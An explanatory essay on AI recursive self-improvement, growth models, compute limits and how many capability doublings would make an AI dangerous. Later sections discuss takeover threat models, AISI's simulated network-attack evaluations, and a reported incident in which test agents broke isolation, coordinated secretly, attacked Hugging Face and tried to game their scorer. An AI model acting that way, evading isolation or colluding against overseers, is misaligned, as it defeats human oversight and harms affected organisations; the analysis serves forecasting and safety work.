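An AI that can do AI research might produce some of its own doublings, for example by finding algorithms that get more out of the same chips. Its successor might then find better ones. Researchers call this loop recursive self-improvement. The loop speeds up if each improvement increases the AI's research ability more than the difficulty of the next improvement, and otherwise it slows down.

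### Naam's two calculations

Naam argued in 2014 that the loop would slow down. In the version of his essay that Gwern quotes, designing a mind of intelligence N takes work proportional to N², so an AI twice as intelligent as the whole team that built it could design a successor only 70% as intelligent as itself. If the team's intelligence is 1, the AI's is 2, and it can do twice the team's work, which is enough to design a mind √2 times as intelligent. Naam took this to mean an intelligence of √2, which is about 70% of the AI's 2.

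This contradicts the starting point. The team had already built a mind of intelligence 2, so twice the team's work should produce one of 2 × √2, or 2.83. Naam corrected the figure in an updated essay, where the AI designs a successor 40% more intelligent than itself, the successor improves on itself by 19%, and the total gain approaches one doubling. Each improvement multiplies intelligence by the square root of the previous factor. The factors are 2^(1/2), 2^(1/4), 2^(1/8) and so on, and their product approaches 2 because the exponents add up to 1.

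His other calculation came from a spreadsheet by a reader, Paul Baumbart. It covered several kinds of difficulty and assumed that a mind of intelligence 1 can create a mind of intelligence 2. Suppose that D(N) is the difficulty of designing a mind of intelligence N from scratch, and that a designer of intelligence a does work in proportion to a. The designer can then create a mind for which

D(N) = a · D(2).

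The table rebuilds a few steps from this rule, starting with a human team of intelligence 1.

| Difficulty | First AI | Second | Third | Fourth | Ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | none |
| N^1.1 | 2 | 3.8 | 6.7 | 11.2 | 2,048 |
| N^1.5 | 2 | 3.2 | 4.3 | 5.3 | 8 |
| N² | 2 | 2.8 | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4 |
| e^N | 2 | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.1 | 3.1 |

Naam concluded that almost any non-linear difficulty prevents a runaway, and progress does level off in every row except the first, though the ceilings differ widely. If difficulty grows as N^1.1, progress stops only when the AI is about 2,000 times as good at AI research as the team that started the process.

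### Copies, compute and ceilings

Gwern points out that an AI never has to build a successor worse than itself, because it can copy itself with little effort. This rules out the 70% figure but not the corrected one.

Gwern objects that the spreadsheet holds compute fixed. If the difficulty is N², going from 2 to 4 takes twice the compute that the human team used, going from 4 to 8 takes four times the team's compute, and going from 8 to 16 takes eight times. Any AI that can obtain these amounts can go past the ceiling of 4.

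Improvement takes much more compute if difficulty is exponential. Going from 2 to 4 takes about 4 times the team's compute, from 4 to 8 about 100 times, and from 8 to 16 about 150,000 times. A millionfold increase in compute is enough for all three. Going from 16 to 32 takes about 700 billion times the team's compute. That is 39 doublings of compute, more than even the high estimate of what hardware and longer runs could provide. Gwern is right that more compute raises the ceiling, but it doesn't raise it far if difficulty is exponential.

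Under the spreadsheet rule, each AI also starts its design from scratch. If each one builds on its predecessor's work instead, the ceilings disappear, even with fixed compute. With N² difficulty, intelligence grows by the same amount every year, so going from 4 to 8 takes twice as long as going from 2 to 4. With e^N difficulty, the second doubling takes almost 29 times as long as the first. Naam's conclusion that there is no runaway still holds, but his claim that growth converges does not.

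Gwern also denies that endless growth is necessary. Naam asked whether an AI could reach "escape velocity", but Vinge and I. J. Good, the mathematician who described an intelligence explosion in 1965, never required endless growth. Gwern compares the process to a runaway train, which escapes its operators' control without approaching the speed of light. On this view, the important question is how far above human ability the improvements stop. Even the ceiling of 4 in the N² row means four times the ability of a whole team, and Naam thought the team behind such an AI would number tens of thousands of people.

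### Research output against rising difficulty

Naam's best real example of a feedback loop was the chipmaker Intel. Tens of thousands of people there use perhaps millions of processor cores to design better processors, which then run the software that designs the next ones. Naam observed that this loop had helped sustain Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power, without making the doublings come any faster. But Intel's better chips did not produce more engineers, a limit that an AI doing the research itself would remove.

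Economists have a model that can represent the difference. In the form that Toby Ord uses in his August 2026 paper for Forethought, technology improves at the rate

δ · L^λ · A^(1−β),

where A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1 and allows for wasted effort, because twice as many researchers working at once duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find as technology advances.

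Now suppose that AIs do all the research and that A measures how efficiently their software uses compute. With a fixed amount of compute C, the number of AI researchers is C · A, so doubling A doubles the research workforce. Putting this into the formula gives an improvement rate proportional to

A^(1+λ−β).

Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before, so doublings get faster if λ is greater than β. If λ is 0.7 and β is 0.5, each doubling takes 13% less time than the one before, and an infinite series of doublings would take less than eight times as long as the first. If β is 0.9 instead, each doubling takes 15% longer than the one before, and the eleventh takes four times as long as the first.

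If λ and β are equal, every doubling takes the same time. *Why AI may not foom* compares this case to a bank account with a fixed interest rate, where it matters a great deal whether the money doubles in minutes or years.

Naam's N² difficulty corresponds to a λ of 1 and a β of 2 when each AI builds on earlier work. His chart therefore shows what happens if ideas get harder to find that quickly, but it is not evidence that they do. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) argues from empirical evidence that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. But the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that each unit of AI progress has cost more than the last and that ideas are probably getting harder to find, according to Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there’s an intelligence explosion?* That makes an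 explosion less likely but does not rule it out, because one can still happen while ideas get harder to find, as long as β stays below λ.

The model also leaves out the important possibility that the AIs could work on making their successors more intelligent. In the model, an efficiency gain only gives the developer more researchers of the same quality, so Ord calls the result a "labour explosion" rather than an explosion of intelligence, and regards it as something like a lower bound.

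### Generation time

When λ is greater than β, the formula reaches infinity at a particular date, shown on a graph as a vertical asymptote. Ord doubts that a real loop would behave this way, because the formula assumes that every improvement takes effect immediately. In practice, researchers have to design, train and test a new system before it can help with the next one. Ord calls the time for one trip around the loop the generation time.

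Suppose that each generation takes six months and adds the square of the AI's current ability. Starting from 2, ability rises to 6, then 42, then 1,806, and then more than 3 million after two years. This is far faster than exponential growth, but ability is still finite at all times. If the same rule worked continuously, with no wait between generations, ability would reach infinity within three months.

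Ord proves that a vertical asymptote requires generation times to shrink fast enough for infinitely many generations to fit into a finite period, and gains to add up without limit. The gain per generation does not have to grow. The computer scientist Ray Solomonoff gave an example in 1985, in which AI researchers double the speed of the computers they run on. If the first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the one after that takes six months, and infinitely many doublings are complete after four years. But if every generation takes at least a day, there is no asymptote, no matter how large the gains are.

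Even without any delay, growth can be faster than exponential and still have no asymptote. If ability, A, improves at a rate proportional to A · log A, it grows as an exponential of an exponential. Ord first treats faster-than-exponential growth without an asymptote as a narrow special case, but once he includes generation times, it becomes the normal result whenever the gains per generation grow faster than ability itself.

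Generation times differ greatly between parts of AI research. An AI can redesign the software around a model in seconds, but improving pre-training takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades. Ord expects the quickest loops to run out of useful improvements if nothing else changes. He thinks progress could plausibly accelerate at first as AIs replaced human researchers, then settle into a faster but steady exponential when generation times could shrink no further, and finally level off. Even without a vertical asymptote, change could be very rapid, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress at the human pace into each year.

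### Whether researchers can do without more compute

Under both models there could be a further bottleneck, because AI researchers need compute for experiments as well as for thinking. In 2014, for example, Hertling imagined a first AI that needs 10,000 computers and has 1,000 ideas for improving itself. Each idea takes ten hours of training and two hours of tests, so trying them one after another takes 12,000 hours, or 1.4 years. Trying many at once would need many times the 10,000 computers.

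As with the laboratory testing compounds, faster thinking alone would not shorten the wait, but better judgement could. An AI that tested only the 100 most promising ideas would finish in 50 days. If a more efficient training method halved the compute needed for each test, the full set would take about eight months. The dispute is over how far better judgement and more efficient training can make up for a fixed supply of chips.

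*Situational Awareness' From AGI to Superintelligence* presents an optimistic scenario in which hundreds of millions of human-level AIs compress a decade of algorithmic progress, worth more than five orders of magnitude, into a year or less. A commenter on the newsletter Interconnects also expects fast research, citing the field's progress from AlexNet, an image-recognition network, to GPT-4 in only ten years. The commenter expects that even unassisted humans with a fixed stock of compute could get from an AI that is superhuman at programming to one that is superhuman at AI research in 3 to 10 years, rather than 30. But the commenter also acknowledges that growing compute, for both training and experiments, drove much of the progress since AlexNet. That progress is therefore weak evidence of what researchers could do without more compute.

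Patel gives a different reason to expect fast progress. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, he argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics at which AIs have recently become very good, because both reward great persistence in collecting easy gains that people have missed. The comparison works better for producing ideas than for checking them. A computer can check a formal proof without running an experiment, but researchers often have to train a model to find out whether a new training method works.

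On the other side, Naam argues that accelerating AI progress will take exponentially more compute and money. According to Noahpinion, he also argues in a follow-up post that large groups of AI agents are less effective than many people believe. That objection amounts to a low λ, since extra agents add little if they mostly duplicate each other's work.

In the economic model, this dispute can determine whether the loop speeds up or slows down. Suppose that research output depends equally on researchers and experimental compute, so that multiplying the researchers by a thousand while holding compute fixed multiplies output by √1,000, or about 32. Only half of λ then applies to the researchers. With the earlier values of 0.7 and 0.5, the comparison is now between 0.35 and 0.5, so the loop slows down. If better software also reduces the compute needed per experiment in the same proportion, the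 full 0.7 counts again and the loop speeds up. If research needs researchers and compute in fixed proportions, and compute is already the scarcer of the two, a thousand times more researchers add nothing to output.

Existing data don't show which case is closest to the truth. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls for tests, but a commenter doubts the tests are feasible. The commenter would rather study what stops AIs from doing real research tasks, such as needing large amounts of data or struggling to learn continuously.

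Automating AI research may also be easier than producing an AI that is better than people at everything. Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, questions whether general superintelligence would follow soon after, and notes that companies have concentrated on programming and AI research. Ord similarly warns that even unlimited effective compute might not bring success in subjects where nobody can reliably score the answers.

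### Measurements in 2026

By 2026 the loop partly existed, and researchers could begin to measure it. In September, Naam estimated in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expected very rapid progress and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI.

One way to interpret Naam's estimate is to measure the loop's strength by how much further progress each unit of progress produces. A self-sustaining loop has a strength of at least 1, so his estimate would put the present loop at 0.1 to 0.2. At 0.2, each improvement contributes to the next, but one unit of progress leads to only another 0.2, then 0.04, and so on, for a total of 1.25 units including the first.

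Cunningham and colleagues also concluded in 2026 that the feedback was "not currently strong enough" for self-sustaining acceleration, although it was getting stronger. In a system card, the report a developer publishes with a new model, Anthropic said it had found no sustained doubling of its pace of progress that AI had caused.

Anthropic's own index nevertheless showed Claude leading 26% of the company's AI research work by August. By Amdahl's law, even if that 26% took no time, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The true gain could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because people have to check its results.

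Later reports suggested a stronger effect. Woodhouse wrote in *The Intelligence Explosion is Coming* that Anthropic had acknowledged its pace might be twice that of 2024–2025. METR studied the company's internal progress and concluded that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2025. In a passage that Noahpinion quotes, METR guessed that AI was responsible for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. Outsiders cannot easily check METR's report because it relies on unpublished data and Anthropic's internal version of the ECI.

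If the pace of progress has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, progress without AI would be 1.2 times as fast as before. AI therefore makes progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That is a strength of 0.4 on the scale used above for Naam's estimate, at least twice his figure but well short of 1. So the pace can double even if the loop cannot yet sustain itself.

Many forecasters shortened their timelines after METR's report. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thought some were overreacting and others should have reacted months earlier to what the companies had already disclosed. He put the chance of an AI that can fully automate AI research in 2027 at not far under 50%.

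None of these measurements can show how the loop will behave later. Ord proves that whether progress has a vertical asymptote depends on all future gains and generation times, so accelerating progress over a limited period neither establishes nor rules one out. If ability grew by 10% in the first month, 20% in the second, 30% in the third and so on, it would still be finite at every date, although the early months would look like the start of an explosion towards infinity. Ord suggests that governments require leading developers to report their generation times, especially for pre-training and reinforcement learning.

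## How many doublings would make a human-level AI dangerous

Self-improvement that soon levels off could still take an AI past the point where it becomes dangerous. Gwern writes that a human-level AI might "only" manage a few dozen doublings, then trails off with "well…", suggesting that this would be plenty. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as dangerous, how capable the AI is at the start, and what its opponents have.

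### Three thresholds

An AI can cause serious harm if it can do great damage in one field where defences are weak, such as the computer networks of small companies. It can beat the defenders if it can defeat institutions such as a bank's security team or a national cyber-defence agency while they watch for and respond to attacks. It outmatches humanity if all people together, using all their money, weapons and other AI systems, could not stop it from taking control. These thresholds describe only an AI's ability, not whether it would attack anyone or whether a person would direct it to.

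If each doubling of compute adds a fixed amount g to ability, an AI that starts at S reaches a threshold T after (T − S)/g doublings. Suppose that ten times more compute adds one standard deviation (SD) of skill, measured against the people in a profession, so that each doubling adds 0.3 SD. In a profession of two million people, the best person is about 5 SD above the median. People could reasonably call an AI "human-level" if it were as good as the median member or as good as the tenth-best, who is about 4.4 SD above the median. To match the best person, the first AI would need about 17 doublings and the second would need only two.

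Defenders can improve too. If their ability rises by h while each doubling raises the AI's by g, the gap closes by only g − h per doubling. When h is half of g, the AI needs twice as many doublings, and when h equals g, the gap never closes.

### No doublings: strength in numbers

An AI might outmatch humanity without becoming any more capable, because the hardware that trains a model can afterwards run many copies of it. Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* makes this argument about AIs with roughly human skills. If training takes C operations and one copy needs r operations per second, the same amount of compute could run

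N = C / (r · t)

copies for a time t.

Cold Takes sets C at 10^30 FLOP and r at 10^14 FLOP per second, using Ajeya Cotra's forecasting model. Dividing C by r gives 10^16 seconds, or about 300 million years. The training compute could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, equal to about 6% of the world's working-age population. If the training run lasted three months, the same chips could then run about 1.3 billion copies at once.

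Both inputs are guesses. A training run of 10^30 FLOP would be about 2,000 times larger than the largest known one, and Cotra's central estimate of r was ten times higher than the value used here. The table applies the same formula to other values.

| Training compute | Copies for a year at 10^14 FLOP per second each | Copies for a year at 10^15 FLOP per second each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^26 FLOP (largest known run) | 160,000 | 16,000 |
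| 10^28 FLOP | 3 million | 300,000 |
| 10^30 FLOP | 300 million | 30 million |

An AI that reached human level with less training would therefore start with fewer copies, unless it also took less compute to run.

Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?* instead starts from actual use, estimating that GPT-5 produced about 19 trillion tokens a day in 2025. A person thinking at 380 words a minute for eight hours produces the equivalent of about 240,000 tokens, so GPT-5's daily output would equal the thinking of 80 million people. But GPT-5 used between 100,000 and a million tokens on software tasks that take a person an hour. On that basis, its daily output equaled the work of 2.4 million to 24 million people. Combining the two methods, Epoch AI estimates 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to about 300 million. Dividing OpenAI's compute by a common estimate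 of the brain's computing power gives only about 100,000. All these figures cover only the tasks that GPT-5 could do, so they are estimates of how many copies the hardware could support rather than how many employees GPT-5 could replace.

Reasoning models weaken the argument because each copy uses more compute. In Forethought's *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, Ord points out that the chips used to train a model can later run a huge number of copies of it. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, put that number in the millions. If developers reach human level by giving each copy a hundred times more inference compute, the same chips can run only a hundredth as many copies. The 300 million copies in the Cold Takes example would become 3 million.

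The cost of a given level of AI performance, however, has fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. If that continued after human-level AI arrived, the number of copies that a fixed budget could run would double about 3.7 times a year. In October 2026 Epoch AI suggested that the computing capacity under construction could support more AI agents than the United States has workers. Gwern imagines billions of human-level minds running on smartphones, and doubts that the world could stay much the same.

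Many copies would achieve less than a human population of the same size, however, because they share the same training and so tend to have the same blind spots and duplicate each other's work. If output grew only as the square root of their number, 300 million copies would achieve about 17,000 times as much as one copy. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei expects millions of instances working at 10 to 100 times human speed, but adds that the response time of the physical world may limit them.

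Running 300 million copies at 10^14 FLOP per second each would fully occupy about 30 million H100 chips, 1.5 times as many as the industry had sold by the end of 2025. Those chips sit in data centres that people supply with electricity and can switch off. Cold Takes acknowledges that this would make a takeover harder, and that AIs acting openly too early could lose most of their servers. But it argues that AIs could recruit human allies, earn money and operate machines remotely until they had secure hardware of their own. It compares them to a huge population of skilled people on another planet who attack civilisation using only the internet.

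The comparison shows that lacking a body would not make the AIs harmless. But the argument assumes that AIs all over the world, including those that people rely on for help, coordinate against humans. Cold Takes uses this assumption to dismiss the idea that rival companies' AIs would keep each other in check. If some of those AIs defended people instead, much of the advantage in numbers would disappear. So human-level AIs could outmatch humanity through numbers, but only if they are united and have access to physical means.

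### A few doublings: how a small edge compounds

Competition can turn a modest advantage into near-certain victory. Gwern's example is a match between Magnus Carlsen, at his peak chess rating of 2,882, and the 2016 version of the chess program Komodo, rated 3,358. By the Elo formula, the 476-point difference gives Komodo an expected score of 94% per game. It would win a five-game match about 99.8% of the time.

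The 99.8% figure is calculated as if no game ends in a draw, but a draw counts as half a win in an expected score. If Komodo won 88% of the games and drew the rest, its expected score would still be 94%, but it would never lose a match.

At the slopes measured for training compute in Hex, a 476-point lead requires about nine times the opponent's compute, or just over three doublings. At the historical slope in chess, it requires about 93 times, or between six and seven doublings. Even with a much smaller lead, the stronger player becomes more likely to win the series as it gets longer. The table assumes that contests are independent and have no draws, and that whoever wins the majority wins the series.

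| Chance of winning one contest | Compute needed at the chess slope | Best of 5 | Best of 101 | Best of 1,001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 1.14 times the opponent's | 54% | 66% | 90% |
| 60% | 2 times | 68% | 98% | over 99.9% |
| 94% | 93 times | 99.8% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

Gwern gives a similar example from business, shipping companies whose profits are only a few per cent of their revenue. A company that takes in $100 and spends $97 makes $3, so cutting its costs by 1% raises its profit by almost a third. Advantages also multiply when success depends on several factors. If a scientist's output is the product of five qualities, being 20% better in each makes the output about 2.5 times larger.

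Some advantages compound slowly, though. Someone who earns 8% a year instead of 7% is only 59% richer after 50 years. Gwern says that an investor who beats the market by 1% a year can make a billionaire's fortune, but an edge of that size matters most to someone who already has a lot of money or can wait a long time.

Real conflict also differs from a chess match in ways that favour the defender. Chess players begin with equal forces, whereas a newly built AI might face opponents who own almost everything. The weaker player in chess isn't allowed to call in allies or unplug the other side's computer. And a long series helps the stronger side only if it can survive some losses. A 94% chance of winning each game makes victory in a long match nearly certain, because the stronger player can lose a few games and still win. But if a secret plan has ten steps, each with a 94% chance of going undetected,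 and a single detection ends it, the whole plan has a 54% chance of success. With 50 steps, the chance is less than 5%.

A few doublings could therefore be decisive in repeated competition on fairly equal terms, such as trading or product design. They would be much less reliable for an AI that has to succeed every time against opponents with far more resources.

### About twenty doublings: Greenblatt's estimate

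In Redwood Research's *What does 10x-ing effective compute get you?* (2025), the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt tried to work out where a much larger gain would lead, starting from when AIs have fully automated AI research within a company. His median guess is that better software would then multiply effective compute by about a million, or 20 doublings, within a year. At the threefold annual improvement that Epoch AI estimates for recent algorithms, the same gain would take more than 12 years.

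Greenblatt assumes that each tenfold increase in effective compute improves three things at once:

| Quantity | At full automation | Effect of each tenfold increase | After a millionfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instances running in parallel | 20,000 | 3 times as many | 20 million |
| Speed compared with a human | 50 times | 1.25 times as fast | 200 times |
| Skill compared with the best humans | 0.5 to 1 SD below | 1.2 SD higher | about 6 SD above |

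He rounds up generously. Tripling the number of instances six times multiplies it by 729, not 1,000, and increasing the speed by 25% six times multiplies it by 3.8. Without the rounding, there would be about 15 million instances at 190 times human speed, equivalent to 2.8 billion workers instead of his 4 billion.

The initial speed of 50 times also includes more than fast thinking. Greenblatt multiplies a fivefold gain in direct speed by three for working around the clock, two for better coordination, and two for handing some of the work to cheaper, faster models, to get 60, which he rounds down to 50. Even with no further doublings, the company would have the equivalent of a million researchers nearly as good as the best humans, so part of the danger in his scenario comes from where it starts.

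### What six standard deviations would mean

In a profession of two million people, someone 4 SD above the median ranks about 63rd, and someone 5 SD above it would be slightly better than the best person. For higher levels, Greenblatt imagines pooling the profession across many Earths. Someone 6 SD above the median would be the best across 500 Earths, and someone 7 SD above it would be the best across 400,000. He expects human variation to run out between 7 and 9 SD.

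An AI 6 SD above the best human would be 11 SD above the median. Under a normal distribution, finding such a person by chance would take more than 10^21 Earths, so the comparison no longer makes literal sense. Greenblatt suggests treating the figure as an extrapolation of whatever quality makes some people better than others.

He alternatively assumes that each tenfold increase improves an AI's rank among professionals by a factor of 20, instead of adding a fixed number of SDs. A millionfold increase then takes it from roughly the level of the 10th or 100th best person to that of the best person on 1 to 10 million Earths, which is only a little over 2 SD above the best person on one Earth. The two assumptions give similar progress in the upper human range but differ by about 4 SD after 20 doublings.

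Greenblatt prefers the SD model because of what happened in Go. He thinks the best Go program anyone could now train with 10^25 FLOP would beat the best player from a billion Earths, although it would have only three to eight orders of magnitude more effective compute than the first program to beat the best human. Under the rank model, reaching that level would take nearly seven orders of magnitude. But he also suspects the SD model overstates progress near the top of the human range. Go may also be a poor guide to other professions, because a Go program can practise against itself and learn immediately whether it has won.

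### The evidence for one SD per tenfold increase

Greenblatt's main evidence is the improvement from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 on exams that people also take. In standard deviations (SD) of human scores, GPT-4 was better by 1.2 on the law school admission test, 0.5 on the SAT, 1.0 and 1.4 on two parts of the GRE, and 1.9 on a calculus exam, an average of 1.2. He estimates that GPT-4 had 10 to 30 times as much effective compute as GPT-3.5, so the gain was roughly 0.8 to 1.2 SD for each tenfold increase. These scores may understate the gain because GPT-4 was already close to the maximum on some exams. But exams cover material that books explain thoroughly, and a gain in exam scores might not carry over to original research.

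The figure is similar for OpenAI's reasoning models. Scores in programming contests and the AIME mathematics competition rose by about 1 SD from o1-preview to o1, and again from o1 to o3. OpenAI said it used ten times as much compute for o3 as for o1, and Greenblatt guesses that the earlier step was about as large. However, he counts only the effective compute in reinforcement learning, which was easy to multiply by ten only while it was a small share of the total.

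Greenblatt's other evidence suggests larger gains. Among humans, a brain 1 SD larger is associated with an IQ about 0.3 SD higher. One SD of brain size is about 12%, so a tenfold increase in size would take about 20 successive increases of 12%, which gives 6 SD of IQ. He lowers this to as little as 2 or 3 SD under other assumptions about how brain size relates to training compute. The calculation extrapolates a weak correlation from size differences of about 12% to a tenfold difference, and people with larger brains may also differ in other ways that affect IQ. He gives this estimate less weight than the results from AI models.

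In one training run, AlphaGo Zero went from about the level of the 1,000th-best human to above the best with less than three times the compute. That implies about 4 SD per tenfold increase in compute. But progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast, and Greenblatt notes that Go programs took longer to pass through the human range.

The estimates therefore run from less than 1 SD to 6 SD per tenfold increase. The distance from the median to the best person in a large profession is 5 SD. To gain that much, an AI would need about 17 doublings at 1 SD per tenfold increase, 14 at Greenblatt's 1.2 SD and four at 4 SD. If the true figure were 0.5 SD, it would need 33.

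He checks the result using years of progress instead of compute. Suppose that AI takes two years to go from the level of a company's median employee to that of its best few, a gap he puts at 3 SD. If the first year after full automation then brings five years' worth of progress, AI will cross another 2.5 such gaps and gain 7.5 SD. This is close to his 7.2 SD but does not independently confirm it, because he chose the two-year and five-year figures as illustrations.

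Greenblatt's conversion applies to better software, not to more chips. A new algorithm can make a model more capable while reducing the compute needed to run it, but a larger model trained in the usual way needs more compute for every copy. Greenblatt estimates that ten times more training compute makes each copy take about three times as much compute to run. A developer with ten times as many chips could then run about three times as many copies, but one with the same number of chips could run only about a third as many. Twenty doublings of hardware would also take far longer than his single year, if anyone could obtain them at all.

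A high SD does not guarantee a large advantage either. In AI research, the best people seem to achieve far more than the average researcher, so more skill could be very valuable. In other fields, even a far better mind may gain little, because some error is irreducible or progress requires slow experiments. Greenblatt accepts that returns could fall steeply just beyond the human range, even if they do not fall within it. He adds that an AI could often reach its goal another way, so a limit in one field might not hold it back much.

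Greenblatt concludes that AIs at this level would vastly outcompete the rest of the world on cognitive tasks. He gives them about a 50% chance of transforming technology within a year as much as extreme forms of atomically precise manufacturing (building things atom by atom) would, though he says he is very uncertain about this. If he is right, about 20 doublings of effective compute would be enough for an AI to outthink humanity, and could plausibly give it the physical means to win a conflict as well. If each tenfold increase adds less than 1 SD, or if new technology has to wait for factories and experiments, 20 doublings would give the AI a large lead in research but would not decide a conflict.

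### When resources matter more than intelligence

There may be no number of doublings that makes an AI dangerous by itself, because power also depends on what it controls. Military theory has a simple model of the trade-off between quality and quantity. In 1916 the engineer Frederick Lanchester calculated that when every unit on each side can fire at any enemy unit, a side's strength is

q · N²,

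where N is the number of units and q is how effective each one is. A side outnumbered ten to one needs units 100 times as effective to be equal. If effectiveness doubled with each doubling of compute, that would take between six and seven doublings. If it rose by only 10% each time, it would take 48. With no weapons or machines at all, N is zero and no increase in q helps.

Historical battles fit this law only loosely, but the law shows why an intelligent AI without resources could be weaker than a mediocre army. Even Cold Takes, which treats the danger as very serious, says that what matters is the total number and resources of AIs compared with those of humans.

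Gwern would answer that intelligence brings resources. Humanity controls a large share of the energy in the biosphere because of its intelligence, and an AI that could not get out of a single computer would not be very intelligent. Human history supports the general point, but humans took many thousands of years to gain that control, and no other species understood what was happening or organised against them. An AI would have to take resources from owners who have police, courts and armies, or earn them in markets those owners regulate. Access that people grant willingly could matter more than a few further doublings. For example, a company might let an AI run its data centres or spend its money because it is profitable.

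Defenders can also use more capable AI. Suppose a program contains 1,000 security flaws and an AI can find 900 of them. If the owner runs the AI first and repairs everything it finds, an attacker with the same AI may find nothing, because it is likely to miss the same 100 flaws. An attacker with a better AI might find some of those 100, and an attacker who runs the same AI before the owner does could exploit any of the 900. The outcome depends less on the AI's absolute capability than on whose AI is better, who uses it first and how quickly the owner can make repairs.

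### Attacks on simulated networks

Researchers have measured these abilities most closely in cybersecurity. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking over the whole network requires a chain of 32 steps, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, averaged 22 and was the first model to finish all 32, in three of its ten attempts.

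AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a later version of the same model finished six times out of ten, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished three times. The difference between six and three is weak evidence of improvement, because if two models were equally good, the later one would still lead by at least that much about 18% of the time. Stronger evidence comes from Cooling Tower, AISI's simulated industrial control system, which the earlier version of Mythos Preview never completed and the later version completed in three of ten attempts.

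AISI also varied how much inference compute the models could use. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) compared seven models and found that performance rose with the logarithm of the number of tokens, without levelling off. Going from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%. With a budget of 10 million tokens, the average number of steps completed rose from 1.7 for GPT-4o, released in August 2024, to 9.8 for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026.

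Opus 4.6 went from 9.8 steps to about 16 with ten times as many tokens, or just under two steps per doubling. At that rate, completing the remaining 16 steps would take between eight and nine more doublings, or nearly 400 times as many tokens. Mythos Preview completed six more steps than Opus 4.6 with the same number of tokens, about as much as three more doublings would have added. The steps are not equally hard, so this is only a rough guide, but it suggests that a better model can replace a large amount of inference compute.

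AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* found the same logarithmic pattern in shorter tasks, with each doubling of tokens adding about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. Models solved about 8% of the tasks only after AISI raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* describes a similar difference between generations on The Last Ones, where older models level off early and the newest climb steeply beyond a million tokens.

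Costs rise as steeply as sceptics predict, but they start so low that several doublings remain cheap. The average attempt at AISI's 50-million-token limit cost about $10. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of 5.4 percentage points per doubling of tokens. If that trend continued, reaching 80% would take about nine more doublings and cost about $6,000 per attempt, far less than many criminal groups or governments could pay.

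The trend might not continue that far. In separate tests, AISI and the security company Irregular both found that the cost per success fell at first as they allowed longer attempts, then rose again. Beyond some point, the extra tokens mostly prolong attempts in which the model has already made a fatal mistake or run into a problem it cannot solve.

These successes also don't show that AI can beat defenders, because the simulated networks had no security staff responding to attacks and the models were not penalized for setting off alerts. Each attempt also began with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended company systems once it has access, but it cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. This ability is close to the threshold of serious harm, because many real networks are small and weakly defended. AISI is now building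 tests with active defenders, and notes that recent models have also helped security teams find flaws in their own systems.

### The Hugging Face incident

An attack in July 2026 gives some evidence about coordination among many AIs. OpenAI was testing tens of thousands of agents, running on several of its models, on cybersecurity tasks. The agents were supposed to work in isolation, but METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 of them discovered a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. About 700 of them then took part in the attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data.

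Many of the agents had tasks that were accidentally impossible, so they looked for ways to get a passing score without completing them. They divided the work into large joint projects. One agent issued about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and other agents passed parts of the work on. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, often because some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks.

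This weakens the objection that copies cannot coordinate, since the agents in this case shared results and built on each other's work instead of only making independent attempts. Going from one agent to 700 takes between nine and ten doublings of inference compute and no improvement in the model.

The incident also shows how copies can share a mistake. The agents had quickly found a general way to produce correct answers to their tasks, but they did not rely on it because they believed the automated scorer would check how they had obtained the answers. METR understands that the scorer did not check this. Hundreds of agents spent days trying to get around the supposed check, and the attack on Hugging Face was mainly an attempt to learn more about how the scorer worked.

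The evidence has limits. METR's investigators relied heavily on often unreliable AI agents to examine more than a thousand very long transcripts, and their data lacked a small part of the relevant activity. Hugging Face is also a single company, and attacking it is much easier than defeating a national cyber-defence agency, let alone humanity.

Ajeya Cotra, who took part in the investigation, considers the incident far more serious than its immediate effects. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, she writes that it feels to her "more than 50% of the way" from the publicly known cases of AI cheating six months earlier to a full AI takeover. She has in mind the number of agents, their cooperation, the ambition of their goals and their efforts to deceive the scorer. She thinks that within about six months, AI agents will probably be able to set up a hidden operation inside an AI company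 and keep it running. The operation could then bring in more capable models as the company developed them.

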